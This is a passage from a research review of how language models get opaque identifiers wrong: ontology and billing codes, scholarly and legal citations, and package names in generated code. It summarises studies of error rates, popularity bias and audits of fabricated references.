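Bombieri and colleagues also tested whether a stable answer is a sign that the model has retained the code. They asked for the same code *M* times under changed conditions, counted the number of different answers *U*, and calculated what they call prediction invariance:

*PI* = 1 − (*U* − 1)/(*M* − 1).

A model that gives three different answers across eleven temperatures scores 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. One that never changes its answer scores 1, and one that gives a new answer every time scores 0.

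The researchers tested 20 concepts from each popularity group in three ways: ten repeats at a temperature of zero, eleven temperatures from 0 to 1, and the same question in five languages. They tested GPT-3.5, Gemini and Pythia, but left out GPT-4 because of the cost. Repeating the question did not help separate right answers from wrong ones, because the models repeated both equally reliably. When the temperature or language changed, however, GPT-3.5's groups with more stable answers on the Gene Ontology also had more correct ones, with a correlation of 0.95 across temperatures and 0.85 across languages. The correlations for the other two models were lower, from 0.58 to 0.81.

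These correlations compare group averages, and both stability and accuracy rise with popularity, so the correlations do not show that the stable answers are the right ones among equally popular concepts. A famous code that a model gives for every concept would also have a stability score close to 1. Low stability is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than high stability is that it is right.

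### Exposure to the code

A concept can be common in writing while its code is rare. In *Mapping Biomedical Ontology Terms to IDs*, Do, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2024) counted names and codes separately in PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers. They tested GPT-4 on the Gene Ontology's terms for parts of the cell and on the Human Phenotype Ontology, a catalogue of the signs and symptoms of disease. They also gave it protein names and asked for each protein's accession number (an opaque database code) and gene symbol.

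| Identifier | Average appearances of the name | Average appearances of the identifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phenotype code | 22,255 | 1 | 8% |
| Gene Ontology code | 72,887 | 17 | 33% |
| Protein accession number | 19,016 | 29 | 46% |
| Gene symbol | 19,026 | 11,366 | 95% |

The accuracies for Gene Ontology codes and accession numbers come from the paper's counts of correct answers; its summary table lists 67% and 53%, which do not match those counts. For the three opaque codes, accuracy correlated more strongly with how often the identifier appeared (0.31 to 0.33) than with how often the name did (0.03 to 0.14). Papers may mention a symptom thousands of times but almost never print its code. In that situation, known-entity signals might keep a model from abstaining.

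Unlike the other identifiers, a gene symbol can be partly worked out from the gene's name. NEFL, for example, stands for "neurofilament light chain". Symbols are also hundreds of times more common in papers than the other identifiers, so it is hard to tell from these data how much of the 95% comes from memory.

Hier, Platt and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *Predicting Failures of LLMs to Link Biomedical Ontology Terms to Identifiers*, extended the work to GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with 18,988 phenotype terms and 4,023 terms for parts of the cell. GPT-4o gave the right phenotype code 8.8% of the time and Llama 9.3%. The researchers then tried to predict the failures from nine properties of each term:

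- how often the name appears in PubMed Central
- how often the code appears there
- whether curators have ever used the term to describe a disease or a protein
- how many times they have used it
- the length of the name
- whether the code's number starts with three zeros
- how varied the characters in the code are
- how deep the term lies in the catalogue's hierarchy
- whether it has any narrower terms below it

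Measures of a term's use predicted success far better than the length of its name or its place in the hierarchy. About 40% of the phenotype terms had never been used to describe a disease in the curated records, and the models gave the right code for only 0.3% of those. That implies an accuracy of about 15% for the terms that curators had used. Among the terms for parts of the cell, 54% were unused, and the models got 0.4% of those right. Given one phenotype term that the language model got right and one that it got wrong, a statistical model with all nine properties ranked the first higher about 95% of the time. It still identified fewer than half of the successes, so failures are easier to predict.

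Both models did better on phenotype codes that start with three zeros, even after allowing for the other properties, but codes for parts of the cell showed no such effect. The reason is not settled. Hier and colleagues suggest that the models' software splits these numbers into convenient pieces. Low numbers may also belong to older terms, which have had longer to spread across the web. The study recorded only exact matches, so it cannot show whether the wrong answers were real codes or invented ones.

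### What further training teaches

If a model lacks a code because it rarely saw the code paired with its term, training it on that pair should help. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025) tested this in *From Memorization to Generalization* by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B (training it further) on 200 pairs from each of three catalogues, with five wordings of each question. They then tested the model on those pairs and on pairs left out of the fine-tuning.

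The model learned 77% of the practised codes for parts of the cell. It gained 0.7% of the unpractised ones and lost 1.8%, so it had memorized the examples without improving on the rest. It mostly failed to memorize phenotype codes, gaining only 2.5% of the practised ones. Only gene symbols showed some carry-over, with the model gaining 7% of the unpractised symbols and losing 4.6%. This supports the view that a model has to learn each pair separately, because no general skill produces an opaque code.

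Training on the complete list of codes can work much better. *Enhancing medical coding efficiency through domain-specific fine-tuned large language models* describes fine-tuning on 74,260 pairs of ICD-10 codes and descriptions, which raised the share of exact matches from under 1% to 97%. After more training on varied wording, the share was 69% on real clinical notes. General-purpose models therefore have difficulty because they had too little exposure to the codes in training, not because they can't store them.

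Pericharla and colleagues also asked the questions in reverse, giving the code and asking for the name. GPT-4o supplied the right code for 35.6% of the cell terms but the right name for only 18.4% of the codes. For phenotypes, the figures were 8.8% and 0.2%. The researchers suggest that writers usually put the name before the code, so models learn to predict in that direction. Asking a model what its own code stands for is therefore a poor way to check the code, because the model is worse at naming codes than at supplying them.

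Rewording the question does not help much. In *Reframing ontology fact acquisition during large language model fine-tuning*, four wordings of the request for a phenotype code produced accuracies between 6% and 10% before fine-tuning.

### Billing codes

Hospitals use medical codes to bill for treatment, so coding mistakes have direct costs. In *Large Language Models Are Poor Medical Coders*, Soroush, Glicksberg and colleagues (2024) gave four models the official description of every code that the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York had recorded in a year, and asked for the code. They tested 7,697 codes from ICD-9-CM and 15,950 from ICD-10-CM, the older and newer American versions of the disease classification, and 3,673 from CPT, the American list of medical procedures. GPT-4 did best, with 45.9% correct on ICD-9-CM, 33.9% on ICD-10-CM and 49.8% on CPT. Llama 2 70B scored below 3% on all three.

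Most of GPT-4's errors were again real codes. Nonexistent codes made up 2.9% of its errors for ICD-9-CM, 6.1% for CPT and 18.5% for ICD-10-CM. The ICD-10-CM figure is probably higher because those codes are only partly opaque, with the first three characters giving a broad category and later ones adding detail. About 86% of GPT-4's wrong ICD-10-CM codes had at least three characters in a row correct, and errors most often began after the third. A model that gets the category right but not the detail can easily produce a code that doesn't exist.

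The choice of codes also greatly affects the score, so a high score on common codes is weak evidence of accuracy on rare ones. When Soroush and colleagues drew 200 codes from each list in proportion to how often the hospitals used them, GPT-4's accuracy rose to between 75.5% and 83.5%. This may explain why *AI integration in nephrology* reports 99% accuracy for ChatGPT 4.0 on a set of kidney-disease codes.

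The models again repeated wrong codes. On average, a wrong ICD-10-CM code from GPT-3.5 recurred 93.6 times, compared with 3.7 times for GPT-4. Soroush and colleagues found no pattern in which codes recurred. For nearly all the models, the most repeated CPT code was 84120, which stands for measuring porphyrins in urine, a specialized test for a group of rare disorders. A default therefore need not be an identifier that people would recognize. The code could still be common in the training text for some reason unrelated to medicine, such as its use as an example in manuals, but the researchers compared codes with hospital records and not with the web. Several companies' models share this default, which suggests that it comes from text they have in common.

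### Newer models

All the models described so far date from 2024 or earlier. The closest study to a repeat of these experiments on newer models is *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026), from the medical software company Emtelligent. The researchers gave GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 real hospital discharge summaries and asked for codes from SNOMED CT, a large international catalogue of clinical terms. In the setting most like the earlier experiments, they marked phrases in the summaries and the model had to supply a code for each.

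| Model | Reference code | Real code, but not the reference one | Nonexistent code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 29.8% | 55.9% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.3% | 41.1% | 13.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.8% | 41.9% | 19.3% |

The paper's headline range of 20% to 55% for invalid codes is higher because it counts each distinct code once, however often the model used it. When every answer is counted, real codes make up between two thirds and four fifths of the errors. But many of these may be near misses, because the reference answers draw fine distinctions and came largely from Emtelligent's commercial software, which competes with the models. For example, the researchers replaced the older reference code for "anion gap measurement" with the one for "serum anion gap measurement", so a model that gave the older code would be marked wrong. The shares of nonexistent codes are more reliable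 because they don't depend on the reference answers.

"Nonexistent" here means absent from the American edition of SNOMED CT. GPT-5.2 sometimes gave codes from LOINC, a separate catalogue of laboratory tests. For the blood measurement MCV, it once gave the correct LOINC code and at other times gave the LOINC code for the size of a tumour. Both codes are real but belong to the wrong registry, so a check against SNOMED CT rejects them along with invented codes. Retired codes made up about 4% of the distinct codes in this setting, and a check against an old edition would wrongly accept them. Most invented codes were easy to catch because the last digit of a SNOMED CT code is calculated from the others, and the invented codes almost always had the wrong one.

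Extended reasoning lowered accuracy in preliminary trials, so Born and colleagues asked for answers with very little reasoning. In the general-knowledge results described earlier, reasoning instead helped models recall facts they had stored. This difference fits the idea that the models often have not stored the code.

Born and colleagues also found that the frequency of a concept hardly predicted whether a model would invent a code for it (correlation −0.04). This is compatible with the earlier studies, because Born and colleagues counted how often each concept came up in 100,000 discharge summaries, and doctors do not write SNOMED CT codes in their notes. The count therefore reflects how common the name is rather than the code, a distinction Do and colleagues also drew. For example, MCV and other blood measurements appear in a great many hospital notes, yet they were among the phrases for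 which the models most often invented codes.

Two other teams encountered the same errors while building medical databases. *MTDiag* (2026) reports that its team tried to look up concept codes with MedGemma, a medical model from Google, but gave up because it confidently supplied codes that do not exist. *MSeqDR PMD-VR*, which describes a registry of mitochondrial disease cases, reports that models could turn a doctor's description into the right phenotype term but then attach the wrong code. Neither team reported an error rate for assigning codes.

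### What the GPT-4 exception means

The GPT-4 result is thin evidence that the bias towards popular codes disappears as models improve. It comes from one model, and the weaker models do not show a gradual decline. On the Gene Ontology, GPT-3.5 was about nine times as accurate as Pythia but had the stronger bias. The GPT-4 result also concerns only the codes that the model repeated, and popularity still determined which codes it got right.

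The over-representation ratio is also flawed because it compares a model's repeated codes with the whole catalogue, when a model can repeat only codes it has retained. Pythia produced just over 1,200 real Gene Ontology codes, and these were presumably popular ones. Its repeated codes would therefore look popular even if it chose among those 1,200 at random. GPT-4 produced about 11,000 real codes, so a random choice among them would be much less skewed towards popular codes. The difference between the two models may therefore reflect how many codes each has retained rather than a change in how it guesses. Comparing each model's repeated codes with the other codes it produced would distinguish between these explanations.

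Better models probably rely less on a short list of popular codes and more on codes that belong to similar concepts. GPT-4 repeated itself less in both Bombieri's and Soroush's experiments, and its wrong Gene Ontology codes came from concepts with more similar names, but substitution remained common. Similarity and fame can also coincide, as when Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model, named the owner of a famous repository whose name resembled the one in the request.

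Research on general knowledge gives little reason to think that popularity has stopped mattering. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that ChatGPT's wrong answers to factual questions tended to be more popular than the correct ones or more closely associated with the subject of the question. In *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 for factual accuracy on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. *Beyond Questions* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 recalled 47% of the facts about the most popular subjects and 34% about the least popular. The last two results concern what models know, not which wrong answers they give, so they cannot replace a direct test with codes. Born and colleagues did not report how common the wrong codes repeated by their models are on the web, so GPT-4, from 2023, is still the most capable model for which anyone has measured the bias in opaque codes.

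## Citations: recall experiments and audits of published work

Unlike a database code, a citation can be partly right, because it identifies a work by several details. A reference to a journal article gives the authors, title, year, journal and pages, and often a DOI. A reference to a court case gives the names of the parties and the volume and page where the decision appears. A model may get some of these details right and others wrong, because knowing a subject is enough to compose a plausible title but not to work out a DOI or a page number.

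| Error | Example | Does the cited work exist? | What exposes the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real work, wrong claim | A famous paper on language models, cited for a finding about vaccines | Yes | Reading the work |
| Real title, wrong DOI | The title of one paper with the DOI of another | Yes | Opening the DOI and comparing titles |
| Real work, wrong details | The right title and first author with the wrong year and journal | Yes | Comparing each detail with the publisher's record |
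| Blend | One paper's authors, part of another's title and a third's journal | No | Searching for the title |
| Full invention | A title and journal for a paper that nobody wrote | No | Searching for the title |

Citing a real work for the wrong claim is a substitution, and a canonical substitution if the work is famous. An otherwise correct citation can also contain a substitution, if its DOI leads to a different paper. Searching for the title only shows whether a work exists, so it catches blends and full inventions but misses substitutions.

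An invented citation can contain parts of real ones. When asked for papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by their past purchases, GPT-4.1 gave a nonexistent one called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The title begins like that of a real paper on the subject, two of the listed authors' surnames come from a study of the emotions that products evoke, and the journal is real. The rest of the title and the page numbers have no known source.

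### Accuracy and citation counts

Highly cited papers appear in many reference lists, so a paper's citation count roughly indicates how often a model saw its reference in training. In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, the source of the RFM example, Niimi (2025) tested whether a model reproduces highly cited references more accurately. Niimi later extended the analysis in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*.

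Niimi asked GPT-4.1, without a search tool, for five recent papers on each of 20 topics in computer science, and looked up all 100 references in Google Scholar. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described a real paper with some details wrong, and 17 described papers that do not exist. The prompt required structured data with no explanation. It allowed blank fields but gave the model no natural way to indicate that it could not recall five papers on the topic.

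For references to real papers, software scored how closely the generated text resembled the true reference, with 1 as a perfect match. The correlation between this score and the logarithm of the citation count was 0.75. On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in citations corresponds to a score about 0.2 higher. Niimi puts the turning point at around 90 citations and nearly verbatim recall at 1,248, which is only the lowest count in a cluster of almost perfect references. Errors also occurred above that count. GPT-4.1 gave the wrong year, journal and pages for a paper with 12,218 citations.

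Niimi also compared references by citation count, on a scale from 0 (nonexistent) to 2 (completely correct). References above the median of 818 citations scored 1.245 on average, and the rest scored 0.725. This gap is inflated because a paper that does not exist has no citations, which puts all 17 invented references in the lower group. Without them, the averages imply that 12 of 49 references in the upper group were completely correct, against 3 of 34 in the lower. A difference remains, but it is smaller and rests on few cases.

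Niimi also checked seven details in each of the 68 partly wrong references. Accuracy on titles and first authors rose steadily with the citation count. Co-authors and journals were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, probably because people who mention a paper in a blog post or a lecture rarely give its full author list. Accuracy on the year was unrelated to the citation count. Niimi suggests that the model guesses a year from the period when the topic was most active. The prompt may be a simpler explanation, since Niimi asked for "recent" papers and gave a sample entry dated 2023. The wrong year is 2023 in all four of the faulty references that Niimi prints next to the correct versions.

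Fame can also cause errors when famous works resemble each other. Ian Goodfellow and his co-authors published "Generative adversarial nets" in 2014 and "Generative adversarial networks" in 2020, and other researchers wrote surveys with similar titles. GPT-4.1 combined Goodfellow's author list with a survey-like title that belongs to neither of his papers. It also listed Noam Shazeer as first author of the Switch Transformers paper, though he is the last of three. Shazeer co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, so this may be another case of the overshadowing that led DeepSeek-V3 to credit Kaplan with someone else's paper.

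### Which works models choose

Niimi's experiment shows how well a model reproduces a reference once it has chosen a paper, but not whether it chooses famous papers too often. Algaba, Holst and colleagues studied that choice in GPT-4o, a model from 2024, in *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?* (2025). For each of 10,000 papers published in leading journals between 1999 and 2021, they gave the model the title, authors, year, journal and abstract, and asked for as many relevant references as the paper had, about 275,000 in all.

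Software searched for each reference in SciSciNet, a large database of scientific papers, allowing for small differences in wording, and found about 43% of them. The share of real references is probably higher, because the matching was strict. Of the references found, about 90% were among the most cited 10% of works in their field and year. Over 60% were among the top 1%, more than twice the share in the papers' own reference lists.

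As with the repeated database codes, this could reflect which references the model can recall rather than a preference for famous ones. Algaba and colleagues tested a version of this explanation. When GPT-4o produced ten real references for a paper, they compared these with the ten most cited works in the paper's own list. GPT-4o's references were still more highly cited. But many works could be relevant to a paper, so the result does not show that the model replaced a particular right answer with a famous wrong one.

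Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Citing Less Critically*, came closer to testing that. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations, one at a time. They gave six models the paper's title, the section heading and the neighbouring sentences, and asked them to write a replacement with the same number of real references. All the papers appeared after the models' training data ended, so no model could have memorized the missing sentences. The test covered 63,944 sentences with 132,913 references.

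One paper cited a 2024 study for the claim that language models fail at a practical form of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think. GPT-5.1 instead cited "Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models", wrote a sentence to match, and marked its confidence as low. The cited paper is real and on topic, and the new sentence describes it fairly but reverses the point of the passage.

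The models favoured famous papers most in sentences that endorsed the cited work. There, the papers GPT-5.1 chose had about 3.6 times as many citations as those human authors chose, and DeepSeek-V3.2's had about 4.5 times as many. The gap was much smaller in sentences that disagreed with the cited work, where two of the older models chose less cited papers than humans did. In those sentences, all six models cited work 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the humans' choices. Part of this age gap is unavoidable, since a model cannot have seen papers published after its training, but it persisted when Liu and colleagues looked only at older works that the models could have seen.

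### Court cases

Legal citations allow a stricter test, because each case has one correct citation. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the American federal courts and asked four models from 2023 more than 800,000 questions. In one type of question, they gave the name of a case and asked for its citation. The table shows how often the models were wrong when the prompt included three worked examples.

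| Model | Supreme Court | Courts of appeals | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 69% | 47% | 27% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64% | 92% | 94% |
| PaLM 2 | 83% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Llama 2 | 95% | 100% | 100% |

Three of the models did best on the most prominent court, but GPT-4 did worst on it. Without the examples, GPT-4 was wrong for 62%, 73% and 61% of the cases, with no clear trend. Dahl and colleagues report that errors became more common from the Supreme Court down to the district courts when they pooled all the questions with known answers. However, one of those questions gave a case's citation and asked which court had decided it. Supreme Court cases have their own series of volumes, so the citation reveals the answer, and the models almost never got it wrong. For district courts, they had to choose among 94 and were wrong more than 80% of the time. The pooled trend is therefore partly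 due to the design of the questions.

Dahl and colleagues ranked Supreme Court cases by how central they are in the network of citations between decisions. The models made fewer errors on more prominent cases, and for every model except Llama 2, errors fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. Among appeals courts, the models did best on the influential ones covering California, New York and Pennsylvania, but worst on the one in Washington, D.C., which lawyers generally consider the most influential.

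These results show where errors are common, but not which wrong answers the models give. The study's best evidence on that comes from a question about which justice wrote the majority opinion in a Supreme Court case. The models were wrong about 80% to 88% of the time, and they named a few justices far more often than those justices had written opinions. Some models leaned towards the most recognizable names. Llama 2 favoured Joseph Story, an influential justice of the early nineteenth century. PaLM 2 favoured John McLean, who is better known for his dissents and so is an unexpected default, like the urine test among the billing codes.

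Dahl and colleagues add that the models overused both well-known judges and well-known courts, but give detailed counts only for the justices. They did not examine whether wrong case citations pointed to famous cases, so their study cannot show canonical substitution in the citations.

Some models also accepted false premises. Dahl and colleagues asked for the year in which a case had been overruled, though no court had ever overruled it. GPT-4 gave a year 53% of the time, and PaLM 2 gave one every time. Llama 2 almost always rejected the premise, but often by denying that a real case or justice existed.

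### Whether a preference for famous papers is an error

Scholars also favour works that are already famous, a pattern known as the Matthew effect. A model that learned from their papers would do the same, and nothing is wrong with citing a famous paper that supports the claim. Results from Algaba and colleagues lend this objection some support, since GPT-4o's suggestions were about as close in subject to each paper as the paper's own references. Mobini, Holst and colleagues, in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*, compared GPT-4o's reference lists with human ones and found that the citation links among the works formed very similar networks in both.

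Imitation can't be the whole explanation, though, because both Algaba's and Liu's groups found a stronger bias toward highly cited work in the models' references than in those chosen by people. The models' references also included fewer self-citations and citations of direct collaborators. In Liu's data, these made up 7% to 10% of the human references and at most 1.6% of the models'.

Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, measured which papers models cite when the visible signs of fame are removed. They collected 120 real papers on one topic in machine learning, each with between 50 and 500 citations. Each prompt showed a model 30 of them at random and let it cite no more than ten. The titles and abstracts were real, but the authors' names were false, the years were shuffled, and the journals and citation counts were hidden. If the models had chosen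 at random, the 12 most cited papers would have received 15.6% of the citations. Across 11 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, those papers received between 23% and 30%, and the models largely favoured the same papers.

Eight human experts worked through 53 of the same prompts, and their choices were no more concentrated than chance would produce. However, one expert did 41 of the 53, so these results mostly reflect one person's choices. The models' shared preference could come from recognizing some of the titles or from similar criteria for what a paper worth citing looks like, and Alemohammad and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

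The objection therefore holds for open requests, where a preference for famous work biases the selection but each citation may still be correct. It fails when the user wants one particular work, or when the famous paper does not support the sentence it is attached to. None of these experiments measured how often that happens. A direct test would be to ask models for little-known papers by title, record which wrong papers they name, and compare the citation counts of the wrong and right papers.

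### Recent error rates with and without search

A 2023 study cited by Niimi found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were fabricated. Liu and colleagues made the most recent large measurement of models without search, looking for every reference in Dimensions, a database of publications.

| Source of the references | Share found in the database |
|---|---|
| Human authors | 86.7% |
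| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 71.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.5% |

The database lacked 13% of the works that human authors cited, so a reference missing from it may still be correct. Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 search the web for 100 of GPT-5.1's missing titles, and it classified 79 as either inaccurate titles of real works or inventions. If that share holds for all of GPT-5.1's missing references, about 23% of everything it cited had a wrong title or did not exist. This is a rate for forced guesses, because the prompt fixed the number of references and told the model to give its best guess when unsure.

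The matching could also hide substitutions. Liu and colleagues looked up the DOI first and used the title only if the DOI was missing or malformed. A reference with the right title but another paper's DOI would therefore count as found and be analyzed as a citation of the other paper. They did not match authors' names, so a real title with the wrong authors would also count as found.

Models rarely invent references when the prompt contains the papers to choose from. In the experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, which used such prompts, no model averaged more than 1.2% invented references. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, both newer than any that Liu and colleagues tested. But this task is easier than searching, because the model doesn't have to find the papers.

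Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-5.1 live web search and found that it still cited work critically just as rarely, but they did not report whether it invented fewer references. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering. Those tools are now at least a year old. So there is good evidence that current models rarely invent references when they are given the real ones, but no comparable figure for how often they do so when they have to search.

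### Audits of published papers

Unlike an experiment, an audit of published work can count only the false references that remain after authors, reviewers and editors have had a chance to remove them. The auditors usually cannot tell which of these came from a model.

Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from the 2024 and 2025 editions of ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language processing. They found nearly 300 papers with at least one reference that matches no existing work. Half of these papers came from EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the conferences.

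GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine-learning conference. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the company's software flagged references it could not confirm through web searches, academic databases, DOIs or links, and staff then checked each one. They confirmed 100 false references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Three to five reviewers had read each paper before it was accepted.

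*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, shows why checking by hand matters. The auditors examined 464 suspicious references and confirmed that 30 of them, in 14 papers, contained fabricated details. Counting every suspicious reference would have made the total about 15 times as high. At SIGCSE TS, the only conference with complete data for both years, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. These numbers are small enough that one paper can change them noticeably, since a single paper at another conference had seven confirmed cases.

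Two much larger audits appeared in 2026, and *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) compares them. The audit by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet* covered 125.6 million references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with such a reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Zhao and colleagues covered a similar number of papers from four collections and estimated that about 147,000 false references appeared in 2025.

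Zhao's estimate for a single year is 36 times Topaz's count for more than three years. The studies covered different literatures, and Topaz counted individual fabrications while Zhao estimated a total, so neither figure represents science as a whole. The evidence that fabrication is increasing is stronger than the evidence for how common it is, because both studies and the conference audits found an increase.

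These audits all looked for references that match no work or contain fabricated details. They were not designed to detect an accurate reference to a real paper that does not say what it is cited for, so they may miss the errors most likely to reach print. An author who searches for an invented paper will discover that it does not exist, but one who searches for a famous paper will find it, and may never read it closely enough to notice that it does not support the claim.

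### Court filings

Courts sometimes catch that error because judges and opposing lawyers have reason to read the cases that a filing relies on. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public list of court decisions about filings with AI-generated errors. With a few exceptions, it includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore generally omits cases where only the other side made that accusation, as well as false citations that no court noticed.

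The list had about 712 decisions in December 2025, some 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). A copy from April 2026 had 1,352. The software vendor Vaquill reports a total of 2,184 by October 10, 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Part of the growth may come from judges who have learned to check citations.

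Charlotin's list is still the only one of these sources that records misuse of real works. According to Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, Charlotin separates fabricated cases from false quotations, misrepresentations of real cases, and citations of cases that a later court has overturned. Some court rules now require more than checking that a cited authority exists. A 2026 rule change, which UNC Law Library quotes, requires filings to include verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

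## Experiments with package names in generated code

An invented package name is easier to catch than a false citation, because the installation fails when a programmer tries to run the code. Most experiments with package names count only invented names. The nearest evidence on whether models substitute a famous package for the right one comes from studies of which libraries they choose when the user doesn't specify one.

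### Install names and import names

A package is a bundle of code that programmers publish for others to reuse. *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain* (Li and Gao, 2025) explains that when a Python programmer types "pip install" and a name, the pip program downloads the package registered under that name on PyPI, in its latest version unless the command specifies another. JavaScript programmers do the same with "npm install". The name alone determines which package is installed, so a command with another package's name installs that package instead.

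Once the package is installed, the program has to import it. Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) explain in *We Have a Package for You!* that an import statement refers to a module, a piece of code inside the package, rather than the package itself. The package's author can name its modules freely. For example, a programmer who installs scikit-learn, a popular machine-learning library, imports it as sklearn. Two packages may also contain modules with the same name. Other modules belong to the standard library, which comes with the programming language and needs no installation.

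An import statement does not necessarily show which package the code needs. Researchers who look up import names in a registry will mark some correct code as hallucinated, and they may make the same mistake with standard-library modules. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* therefore calculates its rates with and without a correction for the standard library, and the detector in *Names Can Hurt* (2026) matches import names to packages. Much of the disagreement between published rates comes from differences in how researchers extracted the names.

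### The 2024 baseline

Spracklen and colleagues carried out the first large study, testing three commercial GPT models and 13 open ones, most with 34 billion parameters or fewer. Half of the prompts were popular questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow. Llama 2 wrote the other half from the descriptions of the most downloaded packages. All 16 models answered in Python and 14 also in JavaScript, which gave 576,000 code samples.

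The researchers collected package names from install commands rather than import statements, which are ambiguous. Only 7% of the outputs contained an install command, so they also gave each model the code it had written and asked which packages the code needed. They then repeated the original prompt and asked which packages would be useful. They compared every name with lists of all the packages on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

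In a study that Spracklen and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, language models named 2.23 million packages, 19.7% of which did not exist. The rate was 5.2% for the commercial models and 21.7% for the open ones. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rates, with 3.59% in Python and 4.00% in JavaScript, and CodeLlama 7B had the highest, with 26.1% and 35.7%. The average rate was 15.8% in Python and 21.3% in JavaScript.

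Like most of the recall experiments with database codes, this one partly measured forced guesses. The instructions for both follow-up questions said that the answer must begin with the name of a package, so a model had no correct answer if the code needed only the standard library. The install commands, which the models wrote without being asked, suggest that this requirement raised the share of invented names. For 12 of the 13 open models, that share was lower in Python install commands than in the full count. For CodeLlama 7B it was 16.2%, compared with 26.1% overall. The GPT models showed little difference. Li and Gao also found that four GPT and Llama models invented more when asked to recommend packages and other outside components than when they wrote code. The 21.7% figure therefore probably overstates how often the open models put an invented name into code.

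### How stable the invented names are

Spracklen and colleagues tested whether a model invents the same package name again. They took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. The name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, never in 39%, and between one and nine times in the remaining 18%.

The researchers conclude that many invented package names are persistent rather than random, but their settings may partly explain why some names recur and others don't. In the main experiment, the models wrote code at a temperature of 0.7 but listed packages at 0.01, where answers hardly vary. If the repeat test used these settings, a name that came from the original prompt would recur almost every time, while a name that came from the generated code could disappear when the code changed. A programmer who uses a chatbot at its normal temperature might see less repetition.

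The researchers also barred four models from choosing improbable tokens, which should remove invented names that arise from a rare draw. The rate of invention rose slightly, which is better evidence that the inventions are not just unlucky draws. An invented name can evidently be the model's most probable answer, much as we would expect from the worked example of the famous string, although here the package does not exist. Raising the temperature still increased the rate of invention. At the highest setting, GPT-3.5 invented 31.8% of its packages and GPT-4 8.9%, and the open models invented more packages than they named correctly.

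Most of the invented Python names were not misspellings of real ones. Only 13.4% were within two edits of a registered package, where an edit adds, deletes or changes one character, and nearly half were at least six edits away. Only 0.17% were names of packages that had disappeared from PyPI. Another 8.7% were names of real JavaScript packages, an error similar to GPT-5.2 giving LOINC codes in place of SNOMED CT codes.

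When asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek's 6.7-billion-parameter model identified the names they had invented with more than 75% accuracy. CodeLlama 7B called most names valid, including the invented ones. The first three models therefore had some information about which packages exist but failed to use it while writing code.

### Frontier models in 2026

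*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same prompts in April 2026. For the fourth version, from November 2026, Churilov rechecked every name and replaced all the earlier figures. This version covers 199,840 responses and reports both the share of package names that were invented (the rate per mention) and the share of responses that contain at least one invented name (the rate per response).

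| Model | Per mention | Python only | JavaScript only | Per response | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% | 2.04% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% | 1.67% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% | 2.74% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% | 2.93% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% | 2.67% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

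The Python and JavaScript columns also show rates per mention. On that measure, the differences between Gemini, DeepSeek and GPT-5.4-mini are small enough to be due to chance.

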